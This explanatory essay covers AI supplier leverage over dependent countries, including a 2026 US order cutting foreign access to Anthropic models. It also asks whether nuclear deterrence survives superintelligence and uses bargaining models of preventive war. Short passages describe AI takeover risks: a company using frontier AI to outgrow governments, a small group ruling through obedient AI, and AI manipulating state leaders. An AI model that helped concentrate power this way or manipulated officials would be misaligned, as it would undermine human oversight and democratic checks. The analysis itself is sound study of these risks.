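
A country that adopts foreign AI may grow rich and still lose bargaining power, because its supplier can threaten to cut it off. Anton Leicht compares AI to oil in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025). Oil producers have seldom needed to stop deliveries altogether, since they could pressure customers by adjusting the flow. An AI supplier could similarly delay a new model, limit a country's usage or attach conditions to a licence. Chatham House notes that most countries also depend almost entirely on American companies for cloud computing, so many rent the computers as well as the models.

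In 2026 the United States showed how quickly it could withhold AI. Anthropic had offered its Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding software weaknesses, only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, and foreign access was patchy. According to AESOP Academy (2026), Japan's three largest banks learned in meetings with the American treasury secretary that they would get Mythos, and in May Japan's finance minister said they would have it within two weeks. Payment Expert (2026) reported that European banks were still waiting that month and that OpenAI offered them its GPT-5.5 instead.

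On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 is a more widely available version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that another company had told the government it could get around the safeguards on Mythos. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic objected that the reported weakness was narrow and that competing models could do the same things.

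Britain asked for an exemption, but an unnamed source told the *Telegraph* that it had "zero chance". City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* described growing fears of an American "kill switch". The immediate damage was probably small. The Dutch outlet IO+ pointed out in *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) that the models were so new that probably no European company had built its business on them.

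The government first let about 100 organisations back onto Mythos 5, then lifted the restrictions for everyone at the end of June. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The European Union said it would intensify its talks with Anthropic about Mythos, but insisted that its laws were "not up for negotiation". A minister from the United Arab Emirates asked for trusted partners to help design such controls instead of having them imposed. The week before, the EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains and critical minerals, even though Washington was still withholding the strongest models from them.

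Access remained uneven in the autumn. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, no organisation outside the United States received it, according to a letter from the head of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI usually tests such models before release, but it did not receive this one. It did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in advance. In its September announcement of that model, OpenAI promised access to a limited group of organisations first and to paying ChatGPT users within days.

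Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior official's explanation that "they're American companies". Britain replied that the two countries were still working closely and that the risks "do not stop at national borders". Anthropic said it was working with the American government to offer Mythos 5.1 to international partners as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*.

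Google took a similar approach with Gemini 4 Argon, although it chose the restriction itself. It offered the model to vetted cybersecurity partners on 30 September (Business Today, *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*), and Kavukcuoglu announced general access on 13 October (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). By 18 November Google had replaced Argon in its app with a newer model (Jagran Josh, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon*, 2026). The two weeks of restricted access were therefore more than a quarter of the seven weeks before Argon was replaced. When models are replaced this quickly, a short delay in access can keep a customer permanently one version behind.

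The June episode showed that an American government could cut off its closest allies within hours, and that their objections would not change its mind. This was not blackmail in the ordinary sense, because the stated reason for the order was security, it also affected American customers, and Washington did not publicly demand anything from foreign governments in return for lifting it. But a later government could use the same power to make demands, and the threat would be much more serious if hospitals, factories and armies relied on the models.

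### What limits the supplier's threat

The most obvious protection is to have another supplier, but this doesn't help against a government that controls all the suppliers. Anthropic's absence gave OpenAI a chance to win new customers, for example, and it made an offer to the European banks. Competition of this kind keeps prices down, but Washington can restrict both companies. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June at the US administration's request. Only a supplier outside Washington's reach would help against such an order, and at the frontier that currently means a Chinese one.

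Open-weight models are harder to withhold, because nobody can remotely switch off a copy that a country runs on its own computers. Chatham House considers dependence on them much better than dependence on closed models. Countries that use them still rely on foreign companies to publish the next version and on foreign chips to run it. Leicht suggests that even China might stop publishing its best models if they became too easy to misuse. Open-weight models therefore offer less protection the further they fall behind closed ones. The gap was small on public leaderboards in early 2026, but it may be larger in the abilities that matter most.

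Some countries can also threaten the country leading in AI. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC is the largest contract manufacturer of chips. As long as America needs these companies to build its AI, it has a strong reason not to press their governments too hard. That protection would weaken if AI helped America to replace the companies, or once America had enough chips to do without new ones for a while.

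These limits probably make a prolonged cut-off of America's allies unattractive in 2026. The leader would lose revenue, push customers towards China and endanger its own supply of chips. But these risks deter the leader only while it still needs its customers and suppliers, and if the growth argument is right, the leader would need them less each year.

### Relative decline and absolute loss

In the growth example, the rest of the world is 34 percent richer after ten years, but its share of output has fallen from 75 to 23 percent. This decline is relative to the leader. It would be absolute if the other countries became poorer, for example because the leader cut them off from technology they relied on.

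A country with a much larger economy can threaten other states' independence through what it can buy. Military strength is relative, so a country whose army was adequate last year can become defenceless, even as it grows richer, if its rival's army grows fast enough. A leader with three quarters of world output could also outbid everyone else for companies, land and political support. Relative decline doesn't by itself end a country's independence. The American economy is already about eight times as large as Britain's, and many states with far less than 1 percent of world output still make their own laws.

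Absolute loss matters more for coercion, because a government gives way when a threat would deprive its people of something they can't do without. Dependence on foreign AI makes such a loss possible, and prosperity can make it worse. Suppose a country uses rented AI to grow by 10 percent a year for ten years instead of 3 percent. It becomes about 2.6 times as rich instead of 1.3 times. If the supplier then cuts it off and its income falls to what it would have been without AI, it loses nearly half its income. The real loss could be greater, since by then it might have lost the firms and skills it would need to manage without AI.

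A country could therefore fall far behind and stay independent if it could feed, supply and defend itself. Relying on a supplier it couldn't refuse could cost it its freedom of action even if it kept pace. Relative decline threatens sovereignty most when a country can't defend itself or retaliate against a supplier that cuts it off. Many middle powers would end up in the worst position, both far behind and dependent, if they adopted American AI while America stopped needing them.

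### Losing leverage inside the leading state

The same reasoning applies within the leading state, where the government depends on the company that builds the system. Segal points out that the leading laboratories understand their technology better than regulators do and could set technical standards before any government does. Davidson considers a more extreme case in which one company gets a monopoly on frontier AI and uses it to outgrow the rest of the world. The company would fight regulation in the courts and try to make the government too reliant on its services to act against it.

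To succeed, the company would also need more physical capital than everyone else combined. Davidson puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. If a company started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson originally thought this unlikely, because he expected capital to take about a year to double soon after human-level AI. He later judged it more plausible for a company that had already been through a software intelligence explosion. He also notes that a government would have very strong security reasons to intervene while it still could.

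So far the American government clearly has more bargaining power than the AI companies. According to Axios, officials first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release of its June models, and when that failed they ordered it to restrict them. The company complied the same day. By July the administration was deciding which customers could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, 2026). But the government had also begun to depend on the companies. The National Security Agency was using Mythos when the order came, and Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) lists it among those affected. An administration that wanted to punish a company whose systems ran its intelligence work would have to consider the harm to itself.

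Elected representatives can lose control even if the government keeps it. A legislature can restrain a president or prime minister, who needs it to pass laws and approve spending, and officials and soldiers may refuse to carry out illegal orders. If AI did the work of those officials and soldiers, far fewer people could refuse. Davidson warns that a small group with obedient AI systems could automate much of the government and gain unprecedented control over the country. A legislature might still have the legal right to stop such a group, but it would have nobody to enforce its decision.

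Congress has so far played a small part in deciding who may use frontier AI. The June restrictions came in a letter from the commerce secretary. The administration reviews new models for up to 30 days under a voluntary framework that it has not published, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. In the same article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he had expected Congress to pass basic rules after he testified in 2023, and that it still had not. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants it to do so under a law with clear, public procedures. Congress could still pass such a law, and would be in a stronger position if it did so while the executive still relied on people to carry out its orders.

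## Whether nuclear weapons still protect a state that has no superintelligence

A state that has lost its economic leverage may still be too dangerous to attack. If enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack, and someone could still order their launch, it could retaliate, an ability called second-strike capability. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that this kind of deterrence is much of the reason the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war.

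### How a weak state can deter a strong one

In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI, from today's systems to superintelligence, is unlikely to undo the protection that nuclear weapons give weak states. His example is North Korea, which has about 7 percent of America's population and 2 percent of China's, and a tiny economy compared with either. Before nuclear weapons existed, a country like that would have been almost helpless against a determined major power unless another one protected it. Because North Korea now has nuclear weapons, no state can safely invade it.

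Fearon takes his explanation from Thomas Schelling, a Cold War strategist. Before nuclear weapons, a bigger economy paid for a bigger army, which usually won. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Even when it is losing on the battlefield, it can raise the risk of nuclear war, or use a few nuclear weapons, until the other side decides that victory isn't worth it. Fearon compares the earlier conflicts between major powers to wrestling matches, and conflicts between nuclear states to auctions in which each side bids the risk it is willing to run. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, as a regime fighting for its survival usually does.

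Nuclear weapons protect some things much better than others, because a threat to risk one's own destruction is believable when an enemy is marching on the capital but hardly believable in a dispute over tariffs. North Korea is an imperfect test of how well nuclear weapons protect a state, because Seoul is close enough to the border that the North could do it terrible damage with conventional missiles.

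States have different ways of making sure they could retaliate. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described some of them to 80,000 Hours in March 2026. The United States spreads its weapons among submarines, bombers and underground silos. Russia and China also put missiles on trucks. Britain relies entirely on submarines, each carrying a sealed letter that may tell the commander to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to trigger retaliation automatically if its leaders were dead.

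### The case that superintelligence could cancel the deterrent

To attack a nuclear-armed state safely, a leader in AI would have to destroy almost all of that state's nuclear weapons before it could launch them, or intercept almost everything it launched. Cyber attacks on the networks that carry launch orders might give the attacker some extra time.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a superintelligence could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. Better sensors and analysis would find the quietest submarines and the trucks that carry missiles. Swarms of tiny drones would sabotage weapons on the ground, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He also expects inventions nobody has thought of yet, perhaps including a way to deactivate nuclear weapons remotely. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would let a state destroy a rival's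 military power without significant casualties of its own, and that a few months might be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage that a "superweapon" might give a state. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries but not cancel their nuclear deterrents. It might have, for example, a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure, or a new generation of drones. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also cancel the deterrents, by making the oceans transparent to its sensors, locating every mobile launcher, or building a missile defence that prevented retaliation. The paper presents these as possibilities and makes little attempt to show how likely any of them is.

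In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) makes a more concrete argument that requires neither superintelligence nor better robots. He thinks the obstacle to disarming a nuclear state has always been expense. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the state that wants to retaliate can afford to add missiles faster than an attacker can add interceptors. Pimpale expects AI to do most of the design, testing and paperwork that make military hardware expensive. If that cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the other state's missiles still cost $1 million, the attacker would have the advantage.

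However, the example requires costs to fall a hundredfold, and Pimpale forecasts only about a tenfold fall by the mid-2030s. After a tenfold fall, an interceptor would cost as much as the missile, though a leader several times as rich as its rival could still win. Even tenfold looks optimistic. Production accounts for 31 to 51 percent of spending at the two rocket companies he examines, so if AI made all their research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. To reach tenfold, production costs would also have to fall by at least two thirds. Pimpale thinks AI would cut some production costs too, because components such as satellite instruments cost far more to design and test than to make.

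Missile defence matters so much to his argument because a first strike without it would have to be nearly perfect. Suppose that a state has 100 hidden launchers with one missile each, and that the attacker has the same, independent chance of destroying each launcher. The last column adds a defence that stops nine out of ten surviving missiles:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Missiles expected to survive | Chance that none survives | Chance that none gets through the defence |
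|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 37% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 99% |

Adding the defence helps the attacker as much as a tenfold cut in the number of launchers it misses. America has nothing like it today. Pimpale counts 44 American interceptors in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, each with about a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. He thinks AI could make about 100,000 interceptors in orbit affordable, but most of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth when the missiles were launched. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, which takes the threat to deterrence seriously, estimates that America would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to reliably stop a single North Korean missile. At that rate, 100,000 interceptors would stop about 60 missiles launched together from one area, and fewer if the missiles were faster modern ones.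 That might be enough to stop the missiles that survived a very good first strike, but it would be far too few to stop an intact Russian arsenal.

Aschenbrenner cites Israel's defence against Iran as a sign of what missile defence could achieve. Israel and its allies intercepted about 99 percent of some 300 missiles. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the three or so that got through would have been more than enough to cause catastrophic damage.

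### Why Fearon thinks the deterrent would survive

In the table, the attacker knows how likely it is to destroy each launcher. Fearon's main objection is that no real attacker would know this. A disarming strike would involve thousands of steps by sensors, missiles, software and people, and almost all of them would have to work on the first attempt. Engineers could test some of the parts, but nobody could rehearse the whole operation against the enemy's real forces. A superintelligence could run simulations, but it would have to guess what the enemy was hiding. Winter-Levy makes the same point about cyber attacks. An attacker can't test its malware on a rival's nuclear command network, because the test might look like the start of a war.

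Nor would the failures be independent, as the table assumes. One trick that fooled the attacker's sensors could save dozens of launchers at once.

Defenders have many countermeasures, and many of them are cheap. Lalwani mentions covering roads with netting and building decoys that look and behave like missile trucks. A general can choose what to do by flipping a coin in private, and an enemy, however intelligent, can't predict the result without information about the coin. A state can cut its command systems off from outside networks more thoroughly than it does now. Fearon expects the effects of a successful cyber attack to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered. Missile defence only stops missiles, and a state could deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered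 torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American defences, and Fearon thinks a desperate state might smuggle bombs into the enemy's country in advance.

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, goes further in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). To find every weapon, an attacker must combine readings from many sensors into one picture of what is where, a task known as sensor fusion. As Fearon summarises the book, Geist argues from theoretical computer science that the sensor fusion needed for a disarming strike may be beyond any computer that physics allows, because the problem is too complex and the attacker has too little information. For example, if ten identical trucks drive into a tunnel and ten drive out, there are more than 3.6 million ways to match the trucks that left with the trucks that entered. With 20 trucks, there are over two quintillion, and each decoy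 increases the number further.

Computers seldom have to check every possibility, though, and a good guess is enough for most purposes. An attacker could also buy more sensors and watch the tunnel more closely. Geist's argument has force mainly because a disarming strike requires much more than a good guess. It is probably weaker for a state with few launchers and little land to hide them in. Winter-Levy agrees with most of Fearon's conclusions but isn't sure he would go as far as Geist.

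Fearon also complains that people argue about this subject by inventing new AI capabilities as they go along. He calls this "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game in which players make up the rules as they play. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI at about the human level, but he uses the term for superintelligence too.) If AI could hack into the systems that control nuclear weapons, their owner could disconnect them. If it could then brainwash the people who run them, Fearon has no answer, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five biggest problems in such a world. If it could build a perfect missile shield, the nuclear state could smuggle its weapons in instead. Fearon offers no further countermeasure if AI could also detect all the smuggling, and says only that this "would really be something".

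Fearon argues that people can't have a useful discussion about policy if they may assume that superintelligence could provide any power consistent with physics. The only rational response to unlimited threats would be to destroy all superintelligence research everywhere, immediately and by force. Racing for these powers wouldn't make sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with them.

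This is a good reply to anyone who uses imaginary weapons to justify a race. It is a weaker reason to feel safe, since people have often failed to foresee weapons that physics did allow. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933. The next day, Leo Szilard read the remark and sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Discussing Fearon's chapter, Rendall and colleagues suggest that people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon's countermeasures would probably work against clever humans with much better tools, but nobody knows whether they would work against something far cleverer than humans. Even so, a government can only prepare for threats that someone can describe.

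### If the advantage lasts only months

Countermeasures take time to put in place. Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI gives the leader new abilities faster than threatened states can adapt. If it does, a deterrent will be weaker than usual at times, and the leader may be tempted to exploit those periods.

Pimpale estimates that it would take two to five years to turn a sufficient lead in AI into the ability to disarm a rival. He puts America's present lead over China at about seven months. If the lead stayed that small, China would have equally good AI long before America finished building its satellites and interceptors, and could use it to design countermeasures. China could also see the satellites and interceptors being deployed. Russia, which has little AI of its own, would be in more danger, and so would China if an intelligence explosion made the American lead much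 larger.

A breakthrough in software would be quicker and harder to notice. The United States already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. Winter-Levy points out that if a new system suddenly made sense of them, other states might not notice and might go on hiding their launchers under the same bridges. This is probably the most likely way for a lead of a few months to matter, because the leader could use weapons and satellites it already had.

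A state with superintelligence would still have to decide to attack, and past leaders have passed up such opportunities. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. According to Pimpale, a secret American study in 1983 found that, on generous assumptions, new missiles might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos, but no attack followed. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* recounts that two scholars warned in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending, and repeated the warning 17 years later. Deterrence has so far lasted despite several predictions of its end, but no government in that period had an adviser much more intelligent than any human.

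Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that gave a location for every Chinese nuclear weapon. A president today would surely have doubts, but might have fewer if the system had been right about nearly everything else for years.

The president would also have to decide how much damage was acceptable. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the other 10 percent could still devastate America. The American government has long held that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If the government is right, AI could weaken a deterrent long before it eliminated it, because each improvement would reduce the damage that the country leading in AI would suffer in a war.

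*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that an authoritarian government would have fewer qualms than a democratic one about sacrificing people for long-term security. A commenter on the essay adds that AI systems can be backed up and dispersed, so a state run mostly by machines might recover from a nuclear attack that killed most of its people. The author replies that automation would give rulers a perverse reason to care less about their citizens, which he thinks would mainly encourage them to take bigger risks in a crisis.

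The defender also has doubts, because it can't test its retaliation any more than the attacker can test its first strike. A government that has lost faith in its deterrent may give in to threats it could have resisted. Pimpale suggests that a leading state might therefore build up its forces openly and hope that its rival would capitulate without a fight. It might even bluff. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes and missiles, and that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces. A frightened government might respond by building more warheads or letting more officers order a launch. These steps would help restore its deterrent, but they would also make accidents more likely, and fear of a first strike is dangerous in itself.

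### Outgrowing a nuclear state instead of disarming it

The leading state may not have to disarm its rival. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a scenario in which a state with a huge industrial advantage demands a series of small concessions, none worth a nuclear war. It also holds back its rival's industry with attacks it can plausibly deny. The Soviet Union collapsed with its nuclear arsenal intact, partly because of the strain of an arms race with a richer country.

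According to the essay, China would withstand this kind of pressure because it has its own AI, which it can use to expand its industry and improve its weapons. Russia's economy would become obsolete and its influence would shrink until the country had little left except nuclear weapons. Smaller nuclear states would be even easier to overcome, since most have fewer warheads and depend more on others, as North Korea depends on China for food and coal. On this view, a deterrent mainly gives a state more time, which is useful only if the state can use it to develop AI.

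Fearon and Winter-Levy think economic superiority counts for much less than this. The United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea and still can't make it do what they want on matters it cares about. Sanctions and cyber operations have a poor record against other nuclear states too. The strategy of small demands is also riskier than it sounds, because nobody can be sure which demand will provoke a nuclear response. The essay itself admits that this may depend on domestic politics or a leader's sense of honour.

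Both sides can cite North Korea, whose nuclear weapons have helped to keep the Kim family in power but haven't made the country rich or given it much influence over world affairs. If one country did outgrow all the others, a nuclear state without superintelligence could end up in a similar position, safe from invasion but poor compared with the leading country and dependent on what that country chose to sell it. The nuclear state's government might find that tolerable, but it would mean a large loss of wealth and influence for Russia, and a larger one for China.

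AI might be able to manipulate a state's leaders. Fearon makes an exception for AI that could control people's minds, which he considers fanciful. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is less dismissive and predicts that AI will be very persuasive to anyone who faces it without help. According to the paper, rulers could protect themselves by consulting AI advisers they trusted. A state with no advanced AI would have to get those advisers from someone else, possibly the country trying to persuade it.

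### States without nuclear weapons of their own

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Every other state would have to rely on conventional forces, on allies, or on the leading state's lack of interest in attacking it. Fearon acknowledges that AI could make armies more effective at taking territory from these states, and marginal territory from nuclear ones. He compares the effect to that of drones, which helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Some non-nuclear states might build nuclear weapons themselves, and Fearon thinks AI could make this easier.

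Aschenbrenner's example of the 1991 Gulf War fits non-nuclear states much better than nuclear ones. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a state an equally decisive advantage.

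Fearon guesses that if both sides had advanced AI, it would favour the defender, because attacking troops have to cross open ground and would be easier to spot and hit. But a state without such AI wouldn't get this benefit. He accepts that a one-sided ability to disable an enemy's military networks could make an attack much more effective, at least for a while. The state with the lead in AI would still need factories to produce its new weapons and an army trained to use them, which might give a threatened state a few years to prepare.

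Defeating a country's army is also easier than ruling the country. Winter-Levy cites Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States had overwhelming technological superiority and still lost. But these examples offer weaker states only limited reassurance, because AI could change how occupations work. An occupying power with robot soldiers and police would have fewer casualties to justify to its voters, and AI might make resistance much easier to detect.

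Many non-nuclear states rely on an American promise to defend them, if necessary with nuclear weapons. If the United States took the lead in AI, that promise could become more believable. An American president would be more willing to risk war for Poland if better defences left fewer American cities in danger. Winter-Levy reports a similar argument from people who favour limiting the damage of a nuclear war. They think threats to escalate are more credible when the other side can do less harm in return. If China took the lead, the promise would become less believable, because America would have more to lose by keeping it. Japan and South Korea would then have good reason to doubt that America would defend them.

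An American security guarantee can't protect Poland from America. This matters little today, because few Poles fear an American invasion. But if America came to need its allies less, it could ask for much more in return for defending them. It could put pressure on Poland without threatening an attack, just by saying that it was considering withdrawing its troops, because Poland borders Russia and relies on American protection.

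Britain and France could in theory offer European countries an alternative. Article 5 of the NATO treaty already obliges both to treat an attack on any member as an attack on all. Pimpale thinks it is extremely unclear whether they would use nuclear weapons to honour that duty if China attacked the United States. It is at least as hard to imagine them confronting the United States on behalf of Poland. Their arsenals are small, neither has a strong AI industry, and Britain's submarines carry American-made missiles.

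## Why a leader's promise of restraint may not be believed

A state that expected to gain superintelligence would have a reason to promise to leave others alone, because the promise might persuade them not to attack while they still could. The promise might be sincere, but rivals would have to decide whether to trust it before the state had superintelligence, and the state could still break it afterwards.

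### How a sincere promise can be worthless

War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so two sensible governments that know roughly who would win would do better to agree on the division a war would probably produce. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that they sometimes fail to do this because they can't convincingly share what they know about their own strength and resolve, or because nobody can make them keep an agreement.

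The lack of enforcement can cause a war even when neither government is mistaken about anything. Suppose one state is growing stronger. Its rival would accept a permanent settlement based on today's balance of power, and the rising state would offer one to avoid an attack. But once the rising state is stronger, it will be able to demand more, and the rival will have to give way because it would do even worse in a war by then. Both governments can foresee this. If the rival expects the shift in power to hurt it more than a war today would, it does better by attacking now.

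In Fearon's account, the declining state fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if the rising state isn't planning an attack. Before 1914, Russia might have liked to promise Austria-Hungary that it would not push too hard in the Balkans as the Russian army grew. Fearon thinks nobody could have enforced such a deal, so it wasn't worth proposing. A stronger Russia would have pushed harder simply because Austria would have had to put up with it.

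*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that the speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. To prevent an attack, the rising state must offer its rival at least as much as the rival could expect from fighting. It can concede a great deal today, but it can't credibly promise to accept less in future than it could then take by force. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can keep the peace through a series of concessions, but if the shift is large and sudden, most of the concessions would have to come after it has become strong enough to withhold them.

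*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to superintelligence. A state that breaks a treaty today may lose trade and military partners, which gives it some reason to keep its word. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore such penalties, so its earlier treaties would no longer constrain it. The essay estimates a more than 50 percent chance that a state with sole possession of superintelligence would gain such an advantage.

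### A small model

Suppose a leader and a trailing rival are dividing something worth 1 in each period, such as territory, trade or influence. Both value each period's share at 90 percent of the previous one's, so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The leader will have superintelligence next period. If the rival acts now, it has a 40 percent chance of prevailing and keeping the whole stream, and it loses *c* either way. Acting is therefore worth 4 − *c*.

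If the rival waits, the leader can give it at most the whole stake for this period, which is worth 1. From the next period on, the leader can take everything. The rival therefore acts if 4 − *c* is more than 1, which means *c* is below 3.

Both sides could do better than this by permanently splitting the stakes 40 to 60. The rival would get 4 and the leader 6, which is what each could expect from a war before subtracting the damage. The rival can't get this deal because the leader would break it in the next period.

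Powell's general condition gives the same threshold. War follows if the amount that the rising state can secure by force grows by more than a war would waste. Suppose the leader, which is the rising state here, would lose 1 by fighting. Fighting today would leave it with 6 − 1 = 5. Next period it could take everything without a fight, which is worth 9 today. The amount it can secure therefore grows by 4. A war would waste *c* + 1 between the two sides, so war follows if *c* is below 3.

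A slower shift removes the rival's reason to strike, even though the rival still ends up with nothing. Suppose that its chance of winning falls by four percentage points each period and reaches zero after ten. If the leader gives up all of this period's stake, the rival can take it and still have a 36 percent chance of winning a war next period. Waiting is then worth at least 1 + 0.9 × (3.6 − *c*), or 4.24 − 0.9*c*, which is more than 4 − *c* whatever a war costs. The same is true in every later period.

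The RAND researcher Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects something like this slower case. He thinks superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, unevenly across different fields, and that many of its benefits will take years to turn into real advantages. If he is right, there would be no single moment when one state could impose its will on the rest, and the sudden shift that the model depends on would not happen. Other states might still lose their position gradually, but they would have much less reason to fight over it.

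The rival may also doubt that superintelligence will shift power at all. Let *q* be the probability that it does. If it doesn't, the rival keeps half of every later period, which is worth 4.5 today. Waiting is then worth 1 + 4.5(1 − *q*):

| Chance that the power shift comes | Value of waiting | Rival acts if a war costs it less than |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 3 |
| 80% | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 60% | 2.8 | 1.2 |
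| 40% | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 4.6 | never acts |

If *q* is one third or less, acting is not worthwhile at any positive cost. High war costs and doubt about superintelligence both favour peace, and each strengthens the other's effect. A rival that put *q* at 60 percent would act only if a war cost it less than about an eighth of everything at stake. A nuclear war would surely cost more than that. Secret sabotage might cost far less, but it may also be less likely to work.

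The same arithmetic shows how far a rival has to trust a promise. Suppose superintelligence is certain to arrive, the rival would lose 1 in a war, and the leader promises to leave it half of every later period. The rival will wait if it thinks the promise has a 45 percent chance of holding. It will also wait if it is sure the leader will keep the promise for six periods and then break it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) argue that somewhat raising a rival's confidence in the United States' restraint might be enough to prevent a war, and that a rival that expects to catch up needs a promise to last only until then.

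### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that victory is final. An attack on a leader's AI projects would more likely delay them, and the rival would face the same problem again once the leader rebuilt. A delay is worth less than a victory, so the model probably makes attacking look too attractive. The model also assumes that the rival has no AI of its own, but a rival that expects to keep up has less reason to gamble on a war.

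The argument for attacking now assumes that the declining state will give way once it is weak. Fearon notes that if that state could commit itself to fight later, it would keep its bargaining power and have no need to attack. A secure nuclear arsenal partly provides this commitment, though not against a series of small demands.

Groups within a state can also have different interests. Powell describes a ruling faction that expects a victorious war to help it stay in power, and so may choose to fight even when the country as a whole would do better from a settlement. He also identifies a different reason for war, the expense of deterring an enemy for ever. A government that would have to match a superintelligent rival's military spending every year might prefer to make one dangerous attempt to remove the threat.

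Real governments would not agree on the numbers either. Satellites can show the size of a data centre but not the algorithms running in it, so a rival could badly misjudge how close the leader was to superintelligence.

Even where the model fits, it doesn't predict that a war will happen. Fearon doubts that fear of Russia's growth caused the First World War by itself, though it probably made Germany much more willing to risk war. Gartzke, in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that the conditions Fearon describes are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads.

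### Why signals and laws may not be enough

Patell and Guest consider how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use AI to threaten their survival. They see two difficulties that superintelligence makes worse. First, if a country breaks its promise, a penalty that looks heavy today might be trivial to it once AI has made it enormously rich and strong. Second, the people who make a promise may leave office or change their minds when they find out how much power they have.

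Governments often make a promise more believable by spending money on it, which works if only a sincere government would be willing to pay. Here, an aggressive leader would be at least as willing as a sincere one, because preventing an attack on itself now would let it dominate everyone later. Heavy spending on reassurance would therefore be weak evidence of a leader's intentions.

A public promise seems more useful because it hurts the government only if the government breaks it. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if America gained from the breach. Foreign governments would want to punish the president but might no longer be able to.

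Congress could pass a law requiring the president to consult it before a first strike, but the law would need to be worded to cover attacks by AI systems. A bill proposed in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI attack might not meet either condition. Secret operations would need separate rules, because the present ones let a president keep most of Congress uninformed about them, perhaps indefinitely. Patell and Guest also warn that new rules for AI weapons could alarm a rival by suggesting that America was about to acquire such weapons.

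*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests that AI might make lie detection good enough to show whether leaders intend to keep the treaties they sign. A rival that trusted the equipment could then check whether the current leader was sincere, but not whether the next one would keep the treaty.

### Deals made before anyone knows who will win

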